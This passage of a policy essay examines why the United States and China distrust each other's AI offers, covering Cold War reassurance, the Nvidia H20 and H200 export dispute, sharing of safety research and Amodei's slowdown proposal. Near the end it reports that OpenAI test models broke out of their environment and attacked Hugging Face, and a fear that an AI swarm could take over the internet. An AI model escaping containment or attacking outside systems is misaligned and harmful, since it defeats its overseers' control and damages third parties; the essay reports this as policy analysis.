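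*Economic need* is the hardest explanation to dismiss. Brooks and Wohlforth stress the material pressure on the Soviet Union, and Gorbachev himself connected a smaller army with better living standards. But need explains why he made the offers more fully than it explains why anyone believed them. In 1955 and again in 1989, American officials treated Soviet weakness as a reason for doubt, because a weak enemy may want a rest before competing again. Weakness can also make a promise more reliable, since a country that can't afford an arms race has good reason to keep an agreement that ends it. Officials who cite a rival's poverty as proof of a trick should be able to say what they would expect to see if poverty had made the rival sincere.

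These comparisons rest on very few cases, and people remember them because they ended well. Bowen's wider set is less encouraging. He judges that Washington read five of nine Soviet signals correctly, but often didn't change its view of Soviet intentions even when it did. None of the three troop reductions he studied directly changed that view.

The end of the Cold War also had nonmilitary causes. According to *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999), Gorbachev's strategy resembled Osgood's and helped end the military conflict, but the Cold War was about more than the military balance. Suri (2002), in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, argues that any explanation should include both the leaders and the economic and social changes around them.

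### What carries over to AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) uses the Cold War to argue for an agreement between the United States and China on limiting AI. He compares the present to 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs, though he calls the analogy imperfect. He points out that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up. He thinks China should want to talk now because it is behind and has to fear an American cyberattack.

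The Soviet Union was also behind and afraid when it turned down the Baruch Plan and Open Skies. Ferguson answers that Washington showed more restraint in the 1940s than it does today, so Beijing is in greater danger than Moscow was. But a government that fears attack also has more reason to hide its weak points, so the same fear could keep Beijing from negotiating.

Some of what made the successful offers believable is also available to AI rivals. They can take repeated small steps in different fields. A leader can visibly sacrifice political support, as Gorbachev did among his generals, by imposing a limit that his own technology companies or armed forces oppose. Both sides also face a common danger, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban missile crisis, although officials in Washington and Beijing disagree about how large it is.

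AI training is much harder to observe than troop withdrawals or nuclear tests. A satellite can photograph a tank division leaving Hungary, and instruments can detect a nuclear explosion from another continent. A data centre is also easy to see, but a photograph cannot show whether the chips inside are training a frontier model or serving customers. The section on inspection discusses whether inspectors could find out.

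AI developers also have few options as final as destroying a missile. A developer that halts a training run can restart it within hours, and one that deletes a model cannot easily prove that it kept no copy. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but it gives rivals a model to use and does not limit the developer's next one.

AI rivals also have less time to build trust. Gorbachev needed more than four years, from the test moratorium of August 1985 to Malta, to convince an American president. According to Ferguson, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it expected others to match the model's hacking abilities within six to eighteen months. At Gorbachev's pace, rivals would still be making their first gestures after several new generations of models. Kennedy and Khrushchev moved fast enough in the summer of 1963, but they were finishing a negotiation that had already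 run for years.

Kennedy could also stop American nuclear tests with an order, because his government owned the bombs. Private companies build America's frontier models, so a president who wanted to imitate him would have to stop several firms at once, and Beijing would have to believe that they had all obeyed.

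## Why did Beijing discourage purchases of chips it had wanted?

Nvidia is eager to sell chips to China, so a US president who allows the sales doesn't have to oppose the company. Chinese officials had long urged Washington to relax its chip controls. But when Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 again in July 2025, they told Chinese companies within weeks not to buy it.

### The H20, April to August 2025

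American rules barred Nvidia from exporting its most powerful chips to China, so it made the H20 for that market, a slower version of one of them that fell just under the limit. The Commerce Department blocked the H20 too in April 2025, leaving Nvidia with billions of dollars of unsold stock, according to Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, appealed to President Trump, and on 14 July the company announced that the government had promised it licences.

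The next day Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained the decision on CNBC. He said China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, but that because the Chinese could build their own, the United States should stay a step ahead and sell them "enough that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack". He also told Reuters that the sale was part of a trade deal in which China resumed exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for magnets.

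On 18 July China's commerce ministry disputed the claim that the United States had approved the H20 chip in return for rare earths. Its spokesperson said that Washington had already lifted the restrictions the two sides had discussed, and had then approved the H20 on its own initiative, according to the translation in Pekingnology's *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (2025). On this account Beijing owed nothing in return and could turn the chips down without breaking a bargain. The spokesperson also complained that in May the United States had issued new guidelines against the Ascend chips made by Huawei, China's leading chip designer.

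On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, meaning hidden features that would let someone track the chip or turn it off remotely. Tang reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (2025) that the regulator cited unnamed American experts and a proposal in Congress to put location checks on exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

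Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, citing the Financial Times, describes two informal notices that companies received in August. The internet regulator told the biggest technology firms, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop ordering H20s until it finished a security review, and the state planning agency asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips. Chinese officials had found Lutnick's remarks "insulting".

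### The H200, December 2025 to December 2026

Washington then offered the H200, a chip with about six times the performance of the H20. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent, a plan that critics said endangered national security, according to Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025). A few days earlier, when reporters asked Huang whether Beijing would let companies buy the chip, he answered, "We have no clue," the Taipei Times (2025) reported.

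At first Beijing seemed willing to allow the purchases. In late January 2026, while Huang was visiting China, it approved more than 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026). Reuters, in a report carried by LexisNexis, reported that officials had also discussed making importers buy a quota of Chinese chips.

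The next delay was on the American side. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026), Washington wanted Nvidia to check who its customers were, to keep the chips away from the Chinese military, and Nvidia had not accepted the terms as of early February. By May the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia had still not delivered any H200s.

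By July Beijing had become more restrictive. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 chips in total. For *inference*, or running a finished model, officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) describes these limits and reports that by early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Washington had allowed ByteDance and Tencent up to 100,000 each, but Chinese regulators wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland. The companies could use those chips in Hong Kong, which has its own customs border.

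In the quarter that ended in July, H200 sales to China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue. Its forecast for the next quarter assumed none (Stan, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, 2026), but it then sold $2.4 billion worth. On 17 November Colette Kress, who was running the company after Huang's resignation, announced that it had stopped shipping the chips to China. She didn't say why, or whether the halt was permanent (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of national security dynamics "making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

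The day before, the Commerce Department had filed its rule against Chinese firms' use of American chips in other countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, Morrison Foerster notes. Huang, by then back at Nvidia, has since testified to the Senate about chip smuggling, according to Euronews' *Are Nvidia's AI chips still reaching China?* (2026).

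### What the companies wanted

Chinese companies kept trying to buy Nvidia chips throughout. Liu reports in *Trump relaxed restrictions on a key AI chip for China* that the research firm Bernstein estimated they would have bought 1.5 million H20s in 2025 if Washington had not restricted sales. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card, the RTX Pro 5500, worth over $35 billion at list price. On the unofficial market, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan by the end of that month, about three times its price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington does not allow into China, were offered for over 20 million yuan.

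So the reluctance came from the government. Four motives could explain it, each of which would lead to somewhat different behaviour. The table shows which steps a government acting on each motive alone would probably have taken.

| What Beijing did | Fear of dependence | Fear of tracking or shutdown | Protecting Chinese chipmakers | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told firms not to buy the H20 (August 2025) | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
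| Approved over 400,000 H200s (January 2026) | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |
| Allowed H200s for training but preferred Chinese chips for inference (July 2026) | Likely | Unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| Let firms use more H200s in Hong Kong than on the mainland (August 2026) | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| Still held back large imports (November 2026) | Likely | Likely | Likely | Unlikely |

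### Fear of dependence

Developers write their programs around the software that comes with Nvidia's chips, so a company that bought H20s every year would find it harder each time to switch to another supplier. Lutnick described this process from the seller's side. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry group in Beijing and advises the industry ministry, responded as a buyer would, asking, "Do you really think we're that naive?" He said Chinese companies could get a reasonably secure supply only from Chinese makers.

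A government worried about depending on foreign chips would resist a good chip at least as firmly as a poor one, since developers get used to a good chip faster. It would make exceptions only for work that Chinese chips did badly. Beijing's policy from July 2026 fits this pattern fairly well. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than rely on better American ones, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

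The January approvals fit this explanation less well. Fear of a cut-off also doesn't explain by itself why Beijing kept chips out, because a buyer who expects to lose a supplier can stock up while sales last. Beijing's restraint makes more sense if officials thought that buying many Nvidia chips would leave Chinese chipmakers without customers, and China with no alternative when the Nvidia chips wore out.

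American policy gave Beijing reason to expect a cut-off. In April 2025 Washington blocked the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. The November 2026 rule then hit the computing power that Chinese companies rented in Southeast Asia. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites press reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four countries there, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers they could not ship servers already on order. The H200 halt is weaker evidence because Beijing had already refused most of the chips, and Nvidia might have kept supplying a more willing customer.

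### Protection for Chinese chipmakers

Huawei's best chips already matched or beat the H20 in raw processing power, though they moved data in and out of memory more slowly. They were far behind the H200. If Beijing had mainly wanted to help Huawei, it would therefore have been stricter about the H20, which competed with Huawei's products, than about the H200. Beijing did treat the two chips this way in January, when it considered making quotas for domestic chips a condition of import.

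Protecting Chinese chipmakers is also the simplest explanation for the Hong Kong arrangement. An H200 in Hong Kong makes its owner as dependent on Nvidia as one in Shenzhen does, and Nvidia could track or disable it just as easily. The Standard, citing the Financial Times, reports that Beijing wanted the chips kept outside the mainland to support Chinese chipmakers. The arrangement only partly helps them, because a company that does its computing in Hong Kong needs fewer Chinese chips on the mainland.

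Chinese chipmakers had enough customers in the short run. Bernstein expected Huawei to ship about 700,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, less than half the number of H20s that Chinese firms would have bought. Bernstein analyst Qingyuan Lin said local makers could not deliver enough chips to replace the H20 even if the government wanted them to. But a chipmaker deciding whether to build a factory cares about orders several years ahead, and it needs developers to write software for its chips now.

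American export controls had already provided much of this protection. Lin said the controls created a market for Chinese equipment makers. Bernstein expected the Chinese-made share of AI chips sold in China to rise from 17 percent in 2023 to 55 percent by 2027. Washington's offer to resume sales put that growth at risk, so Beijing had reason to preserve some of the protection through its own rules.

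Beijing's wish to protect Chinese chipmakers is hard to separate from its fear of dependence, because a strong domestic industry is also the main defence against being cut off. If Chinese chips became as good as Nvidia's, the two motives would favour different policies. Beijing could then let imports in freely without fearing dependence, while Huawei would still want protection.

### Fear of tracking and remote shutdown

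In May 2025 Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require high-end chips to carry "security mechanisms" for detecting smuggling or misuse. Their worry was reasonable, since Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Part of the evidence for that estimate is that China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping there. Taiwan records where it first sends the goods, while China records where they were made, so the difference suggests that servers reached China through other countries, though not all of them contained AI chips.

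A chip that reports its location to prevent smuggling would also show an American company where Chinese data centres are, and anyone who can add a tracker to a chip can probably add an off switch. The proposal creates a small security dilemma, since enforcing American controls this way would make the chips more dangerous to their buyers, including legal ones. The same technology could help governments verify an AI agreement, but a buyer who learns of it through an anti-smuggling bill will see it as a weapon.

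The bill had not advanced when Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia, and no law required the H20 to report anything. Nvidia's denial could not settle the matter, because showing that a complicated chip has no hidden function is much harder than finding one. But the regulators had not announced finding one.

If Chinese officials had believed that Washington could switch the chips off, they probably would not have approved 400,000 better ones for the country's largest internet companies six months later. But Nvidia may have reassured them privately in the meantime. Or they may have feared a shutdown only in government and military systems, which Beijing could protect without stopping ByteDance from training a model. The companies seem not to have worried much, given what buyers were paying for smuggled Blackwell servers.

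### Bargaining

If a government refuses an offer to hold out for a better one, we would expect it to want something specific and to accept it when offered. Beijing did want something specific in August 2025. The Financial Times reported that it had asked Washington to lift controls on *high-bandwidth memory*, the fast memory that AI chips need. China's leading maker of this memory was three or four years behind the foreign leaders. Xiang complained that the Americans refused to sell what China really wanted and tried to unload what they considered obsolete.

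Beijing's refusal may have helped it get a better offer. Within weeks Reuters reported that Nvidia was developing a stronger chip for China, and within months Trump offered the H200. But Huang was already lobbying for more sales, and Trump made his decision after meeting President Xi, so we can't tell how much the refusal contributed. Bargaining is a poor explanation for Beijing's behavior in 2026. After securing a chip with six times the performance, it let in a small fraction of what Washington had licensed, while Chinese companies competed for what they could get. It may have been holding out for Blackwell chips or for the memory, but leaving 600,000 useful chips in Hong Kong would be a damaging tactic for a country short of computing power.

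Beijing probably discouraged the purchases mainly to protect Chinese chipmakers, partly as insurance against foreign supply being cut off. Bargaining helps explain why it was so unreceptive in the summer of 2025. Officials may have been worried about backdoors, but they dropped the allegation too readily for that to have been their main reason.

### Was the sale a concession?

Americans disagreed about whether selling the chips gave China anything, and critics saw the sale as a real and foolish concession. Senator Chuck Schumer and other leading Democrats wrote that chips like the H20 offered China abilities that Chinese chips could not. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, warned that the chips would be used to train models for China's military. David Feith, a former White House official for technology and national security, defended export controls as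 essential to American advantages in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026).

Trump called the H20 "obsolete". Huang argued that abandoning the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", and an Nvidia spokesperson said that banning the H20 would harm American leadership and bring no security benefit. By their account, the United States gained customers and lost nothing by selling. The government also collected a share of the revenue, first 15 percent on the H20 and later 25 percent on the H200.

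A Chinese official following this argument had little reason to feel reassured by either camp. If Trump and Huang were right, Washington gave up nothing by making the offer, so it was no evidence of goodwill. If the critics were right, the chips were valuable, but the critics would keep trying to stop the sales and had a good chance of eventually succeeding. The US government was itself divided. The Commerce Department issued both the export licences and the November 2026 rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the department's export-control bureau (BIS 2026).

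The high-bandwidth memory that Beijing asked for would have been better evidence of good intentions than the H200. It would help Huawei make more and better chips, so a government that wanted to keep China dependent on Nvidia would be very unlikely to sell it. The H200 is powerful, but it is a finished product that its buyer will need to replace in a few years. Washington also had a reason to refuse the memory that was unrelated to dependence, since Huawei's chips, like Nvidia's, could serve the Chinese military.

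### What the sellers admitted

Lutnick, whose department issued the licences, confirmed part of the suspicion when he said he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted. Many companies want their customers to be addicted, and he didn't say that Washington would use the addiction to threaten China. But his department could stop all the main American suppliers from selling to China at once, a power that software companies don't usually have over their competitors, and it had stopped Nvidia three months earlier.

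He may also have exaggerated. Some of the Americans he was speaking to thought any sale gave away too much, and the easiest way to defend this one was to say it would hurt China. A more cautious official might have called it ordinary trade, which would have sounded better in Beijing but been harder to defend in Congress.

The suspicion that the H20 contained a backdoor remains unconfirmed. Nvidia denied it, and the lawmakers who wanted location checks were not the people offering to sell the chip to China. Representative John Moolenaar, a leading critic of Chinese access to American chips, wanted Washington to keep the H20 ban.

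According to the Financial Times, Chinese regulators were stepping up an existing campaign for domestic chips, and Beijing was still limiting the H200 more than a year later. It would probably have restricted the H20 even if Lutnick had said nothing, but he gave its officials a quotation to justify doing so.

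## Can rivals share safety research without helping each other compete?

Safety research should be easier to accept from a rival than chips, because a country can keep using a method for controlling AI once it has learned it, without returning every few years for a replacement. The giver also has a reason to share, because the damage may spread to other countries if its rival loses control of a powerful system. But the difficulty is mostly for the giver. Much of what makes a model safer also makes it more useful, so a government that shares a safety method may be improving its rival's product.

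### One technique, two uses

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* is the best-known example. People compare several answers to the same request and choose the best. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the original model to give answers that the second one rates highly. The method makes a model less likely to insult a user or explain how to make a poison, but it also turns a program that merely continues text into an assistant that people will pay for. The ratings can express anyone's preferences. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary for American policymakers, points out that the method would teach a model Chinese Communist Party ideology just as well as it teaches respect for freedom.

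*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of which calculations inside a model produce its behaviour. Researchers hope it will let them confirm that a system is safe enough for its job without relying on the system's own reports. But the same knowledge can help people build more efficient models. RAND notes that discoveries in this field have in a few cases inspired changes to the basic building blocks of AI systems that made them more efficient but no safer. Such gains help developers who are short of hardware, many of whom are Chinese because of American export controls. An American laboratory that explained its models' inner workings to a Chinese one might therefore slightly weaken the effect of those controls.

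Tests can also be used to improve a model as well as to check its safety. If a computer can mark a test of hacking ability, a developer can train a model on it by letting the model try thousands of times and reinforcing whatever raises its score. Testers also need *elicitation*, the craft of getting a model to do its best, because a model that fails a badly run test may still be dangerous. Elicitation techniques can improve commercial products too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This greatly improved results on many tasks, and developers later put the phrase into the standing instructions of some commercial models.

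Even a safety method that added nothing to a model's abilities could help a competitor, because people give more work to a system they trust. RAND compares safety techniques to seatbelts and brakes, which let a driver go faster. A Chinese army that found its AI more dependable would probably use it in more places. That might make the army a stronger opponent, or it might lead the army to use a slightly safer but still unreliable system where a mistake could start a crisis.

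China's researchers would probably discover most of these techniques anyway. RAND accepts this but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress in the top laboratories speeds up sharply. The dispute is now about recent discoveries, since every serious developer in both countries already uses older methods such as training on human feedback.

### The locks on nuclear weapons

A *permissive action link* is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents it from detonating until someone enters the right code. It guards against thieves and rogue officers. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues think this was possible because both governments plainly gained from avoiding an accidental war, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

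The offer also avoided the objections that had defeated others in the Cold War. Moscow didn't have to admit inspectors or give up a weapon first. It received a design and could build the lock itself, so it had little reason to fear that Washington had a secret way to open it. Reagan's later offer to share missile defence had none of these advantages.

Washington did not share the locks with China or Pakistan. In RAND's view, circumstances tended to favour sharing there too, but it was harder because American specialists had no comparable history of dealing with their counterparts. American officials also feared that better control over its weapons would encourage Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness, leaving the world in more danger.

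Invented figures show how that could happen. Suppose a country keeps ten weapons ready to fire, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of unauthorised use in a year, for a total risk of about 1 percent. Locks halve the chance for each weapon. If the country now feels safe enough to keep thirty ready, its total risk rises to about 1.5 percent. The giver has to guess how the receiver will act once it feels safer, and it will guess badly if it hardly knows the receiver.

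These accounts of the locks suggest different policies for AI. If sharing worked in the 1960s because the lock was simple, Washington should share ideas that can be explained in a page and hold back anything that needs engineers working side by side. If it worked because specialists already knew each other, Americans should be meeting Chinese specialists now, before they have anything urgent to share. Three countries are too few to show which explanation is right. RAND recommends a mix of the two, with regular contact on subjects such as risk management and accident reporting rather than technical methods.

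A 2026 RAND framework applies the idea of preparing early to AI assurance, meaning evidence that a system behaves as it should. According to the summary in Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), the framework starts from the premise that "preserving strategic optionality" for future engagement with China serves American interests, and it proposes five lines of effort for doing so. This planning requires no trust in Beijing today. It would matter most after a serious accident, when the two countries might want each other's help within days and would otherwise have no groundwork for cooperating. Until then it does little to reassure anyone, since a Chinese official could fairly take "optionality" to mean that Washington will cooperate when it suits American interests.

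### Rating the areas

Bucknall and his 21 co-authors tried to sort safety research by how dangerous it is to share. They ask whether working together in an area would make AI more capable in general, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw. They apply these tests to four areas where cooperation is under way or has prominent supporters.

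| Area | Advances AI in general? | Helps the rival most? | Exposes secrets? | Gives an opening for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as confirming how much compute a developer used | Unlikely | Mostly avoidable | Possibly, about chips and data-centre security | Yes, a hidden flaw could let a cheat appear honest |
| Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | No, if they record existing knowledge | Hardly | Avoidable | Little, though parties can bend standards to suit themselves |
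| Infrastructure, such as a shared computing cluster | Possibly | Limited, since every partner can see and use it | Possibly | Yes, through misuse or tampering |
| Evaluations, such as tests of hacking ability | Only indirectly | Yes, if partners share elicitation methods | Yes for weapons and hacking, no for bias | Yes, if partners test each other's models |

"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" concludes that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though it does not advise avoiding the harder two. Verification is easier because it confirms a claim that someone has already made. A method for proving that a training run used a certain number of chips does not show anyone how to train a better model. Participants can also limit in advance what an inspector will learn, as the Open Skies Treaty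 did by allowing only certified sensors of a fixed resolution on observation flights.

That rating seems right for designing a verification method but too generous for installing one. The paper warns that work on checks built into chips could require deep knowledge of the other side's hardware, and it recommends developing such checks in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. After the dispute over backdoors in the H20, Beijing would probably be more willing to help design a verification method than to run one supplied by Americans.

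The danger in cooperating on protocols is that a country may be bound by standards its rival shaped. Members of the World Trade Organization are supposed to use international standards instead of domestic ones, so that nobody can favour local firms. But Bucknall and colleagues note that this allows China to impose on foreign companies some telecommunications standards that Chinese companies had pushed through an international body. They treat such cases as exceptions, which may be right, but frontier AI has few settled standards, and whoever writes the first ones will have unusual influence.

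The paper measures the risk of each kind of cooperation but leaves the benefits for others to study, so an area could score well because little happens in it. Two of the authors work at the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Western and Chinese scientists, and none of the 22 lists a Chinese institution. A Chinese team might well have ranked the risks differently, putting the exposure of secrets first and worrying less about preserving the leader's advantage.

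### What researchers already share

Scientists in the two countries share a good deal without asking which of these categories it falls in. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. On AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner and stayed ahead afterwards, according to Bucknall and colleagues, who leave out the incomplete figures for 2023 and 2024. Most American AI safety papers still have no foreign co-author.

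Joint work can benefit either rival. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced *residual networks*, a design that made much deeper neural networks practical and was adopted by developers everywhere. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Both American and Chinese officials could cite this history as a warning.

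Open publication is probably the largest channel for sharing safety research between rivals. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of frontier models. Its later annual report found that monthly output rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a column in Jewish World Review. A published paper is available to everyone, so it doesn't single out a rival for help, and readers can try the method before relying on it. The author gets nothing in return and can't take the paper back.

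Researchers also meet in *track-two dialogues*, which bring together academics, former officials and other people who do not speak for their governments. The longest-running one on AI and national security began in October 2019 between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University. It has held twelve rounds, with nearly 40 experts in the delegations and private foundation funding, according to Yaqi Li's prize essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026). Participants found early on that they lacked shared definitions, which made it hard to understand each other precisely (Brookings, 2025). They wrote a glossary that gives American and Chinese meanings side by side, published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026.

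The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the Safe AI Forum runs, are more technical. Five meetings since October 2023 have produced joint statements, including one from Beijing in March 2024 on "red lines" that AI systems should never cross, such as copying themselves without human involvement. In 2025, 88 people from 11 countries signed the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research. That October, former officials and experts from the United States and China spent four days in Beijing discussing the digital economy, including AI and semiconductors, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025). In March 2026, the Safe AI Forum and scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai compared the two countries' rules for frontier AI.

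Multilateral work continues too. China is among more than 30 countries and organisations that nominated advisers to the scientific report on AI safety chaired by Bengio (2026). The advisers gave only technical comments and did not endorse any policy. China also has its own AI safety research network, which it describes as a counterpart to the government safety institutes in Britain and the United States. The network started in February 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the month after RAND told American readers not to be put off by the lack of an official Chinese body.

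This is more contact than the politics of chips would suggest, but its effects are modest. Li concedes that American standards-setters have no process for adopting the glossary's definitions, and that the people who attend the dialogues seldom mix with those who brief Congress on AI. A scientist who signs a statement about red lines doesn't control a laboratory's next training run. The statement is little evidence of either government's intentions, though it does show each side which dangers the other's experts take seriously.

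### Who is listening?

Talks are also a way to collect information. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that, before the renewed official talks on AI, former American officials argued such meetings would give Washington "valuable insight" into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Li similarly urges Washington to regard track two talks as "intelligence, not concession". Both arguments are meant for Americans who think talking to China is naive. In Beijing they may have much the same effect as Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers addicted, because they describe the trap a cautious Chinese official would already suspect.

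Americans have their own reasons to be cautious. The Chinese safety network includes two agencies with direct government ties, and Li says that Western researchers have to ask whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent view or an official one. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) described the participants from both countries as influential experts with close government ties. Any of them could brief an intelligence service after a meeting, and those who didn't would be unable to prove it.

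R. David Edelman, a former US government official who has taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, answered sceptics in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He said the talks take place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Participants explore ideas, and each government can adopt some or walk away with "total deniability". He concedes that what people say may leave the room. He says officials are too busy to spend a hundred hours on one question, and he hopes the talks will give them better ideas.

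This is a reasonable defence of going to the meetings, and it also explains why attendance proves little about a government's motives. An exploiter would attend as readily as a security seeker, because a deniable conversation commits nobody. But a government that sends people who know no secrets doesn't lose much if its counterpart is an exploiter, so it needs little trust to take part. It can sensibly join a workshop on definitions while refusing to build a computing cluster with the same people.

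Organisers can reduce the risk further by limiting what they disclose. *International AI Safety Dialogues*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, recommends keeping confidential who said what and perhaps who attended. People speak more freely that way, but outsiders find a closed meeting less credible, so the guide suggests announcing some of the participants' names.

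### What to offer

Rivals should be least suspicious of offers they can check by reading, such as a definition, a list of warning signs or a form for reporting accidents. These cannot contain a hidden switch, and a government that later dislikes one can stop using it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, American experts have already made one such offer at forums in Shanghai and Beijing, where they presented a method for spotting early signs that people are losing control of an AI system. They had adapted it from the practice of intelligence agencies.

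Accident reporting has the further advantage that China has something to teach. RAND notes that all three of the Chinese AI regulations then in force required some form of it, while Americans were still debating how to do it. Because China would also be contributing, the exchange avoids the awkwardness of seeming condescending. This may be one reason the two governments could discuss a system for notifying each other of serious incidents in September 2026, even as they traded accusations over the theft of AI (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

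Research on dangers from third parties is also a promising area for sharing. Edelman says that both countries worry about criminals and terrorists using AI for hacking or biological weapons. Neither government gains when a gang gets such help, so each has less reason to suspect the other's motives. Detailed tests for these dangers are riskier to share because they come close to instructions, so rivals would do better to compare testing procedures than to exchange test questions. Laboratories have to draw a similar line when they test each other's models.

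A harmless offer is weak evidence of good faith because an exploiter can make it too. Sharing interpretability findings that Washington believed would strengthen Chinese developers would be far better evidence than sharing a glossary, but that benefit to Chinese developers is also why RAND advises against it. Cooperating on security for model weights may be a middle course. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could develop common methods for protecting weights while keeping their own arrangements secret, much as countries already agree on encryption standards. Better security would keep out the rival's spies as well as criminals, so a government that helped to strengthen its rival's security would give up some of its own chances to steal, which an exploiter would mind more than a security seeker would.

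At present, an offer to help protect a rival's models from theft would mean less from Washington than from Beijing, because the big Chinese developers have published many of their best models and nobody needs to steal those. The offer would be a real concession from Beijing, since Washington accuses it of taking American models, but American companies would want to examine any security measure China had helped design.

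## Why do Washington and Beijing distrust each other's calls for AI safety?

A government gives up very little by adopting a rival's glossary or accident form, but in a slowdown it gives up speed, which rivals in a race value most. In September 2026 the head of a leading American laboratory still proposed a slowdown.

### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models' abilities more slowly, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In January he had thought a slowdown impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026). Two developments changed his mind. Since the summer AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and in July OpenAI had disclosed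 that models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, which in practice means China.

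In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) summarizes Amodei's rule that democracies acting on their own can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. If the lead is a year, as Trump estimated that week, American laboratories have up to a year to spend on safety before anyone overtakes them. If it is three to six months, as some Chinese commentators say, they have much less time.

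Amodei therefore wanted Washington to protect the American lead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes him asking it to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted it to act against chip smuggling, Chinese use of data centres abroad, unauthorised distillation and the theft of model weights. He expected these measures, if Washington enforced them well, to widen the lead considerably over the next three to five years, according to a Radio France Internationale report reposted in Aboluowang's *他存心置北京于死地* (2026). The headline, roughly "He is out to finish Beijing off", was meant as praise.

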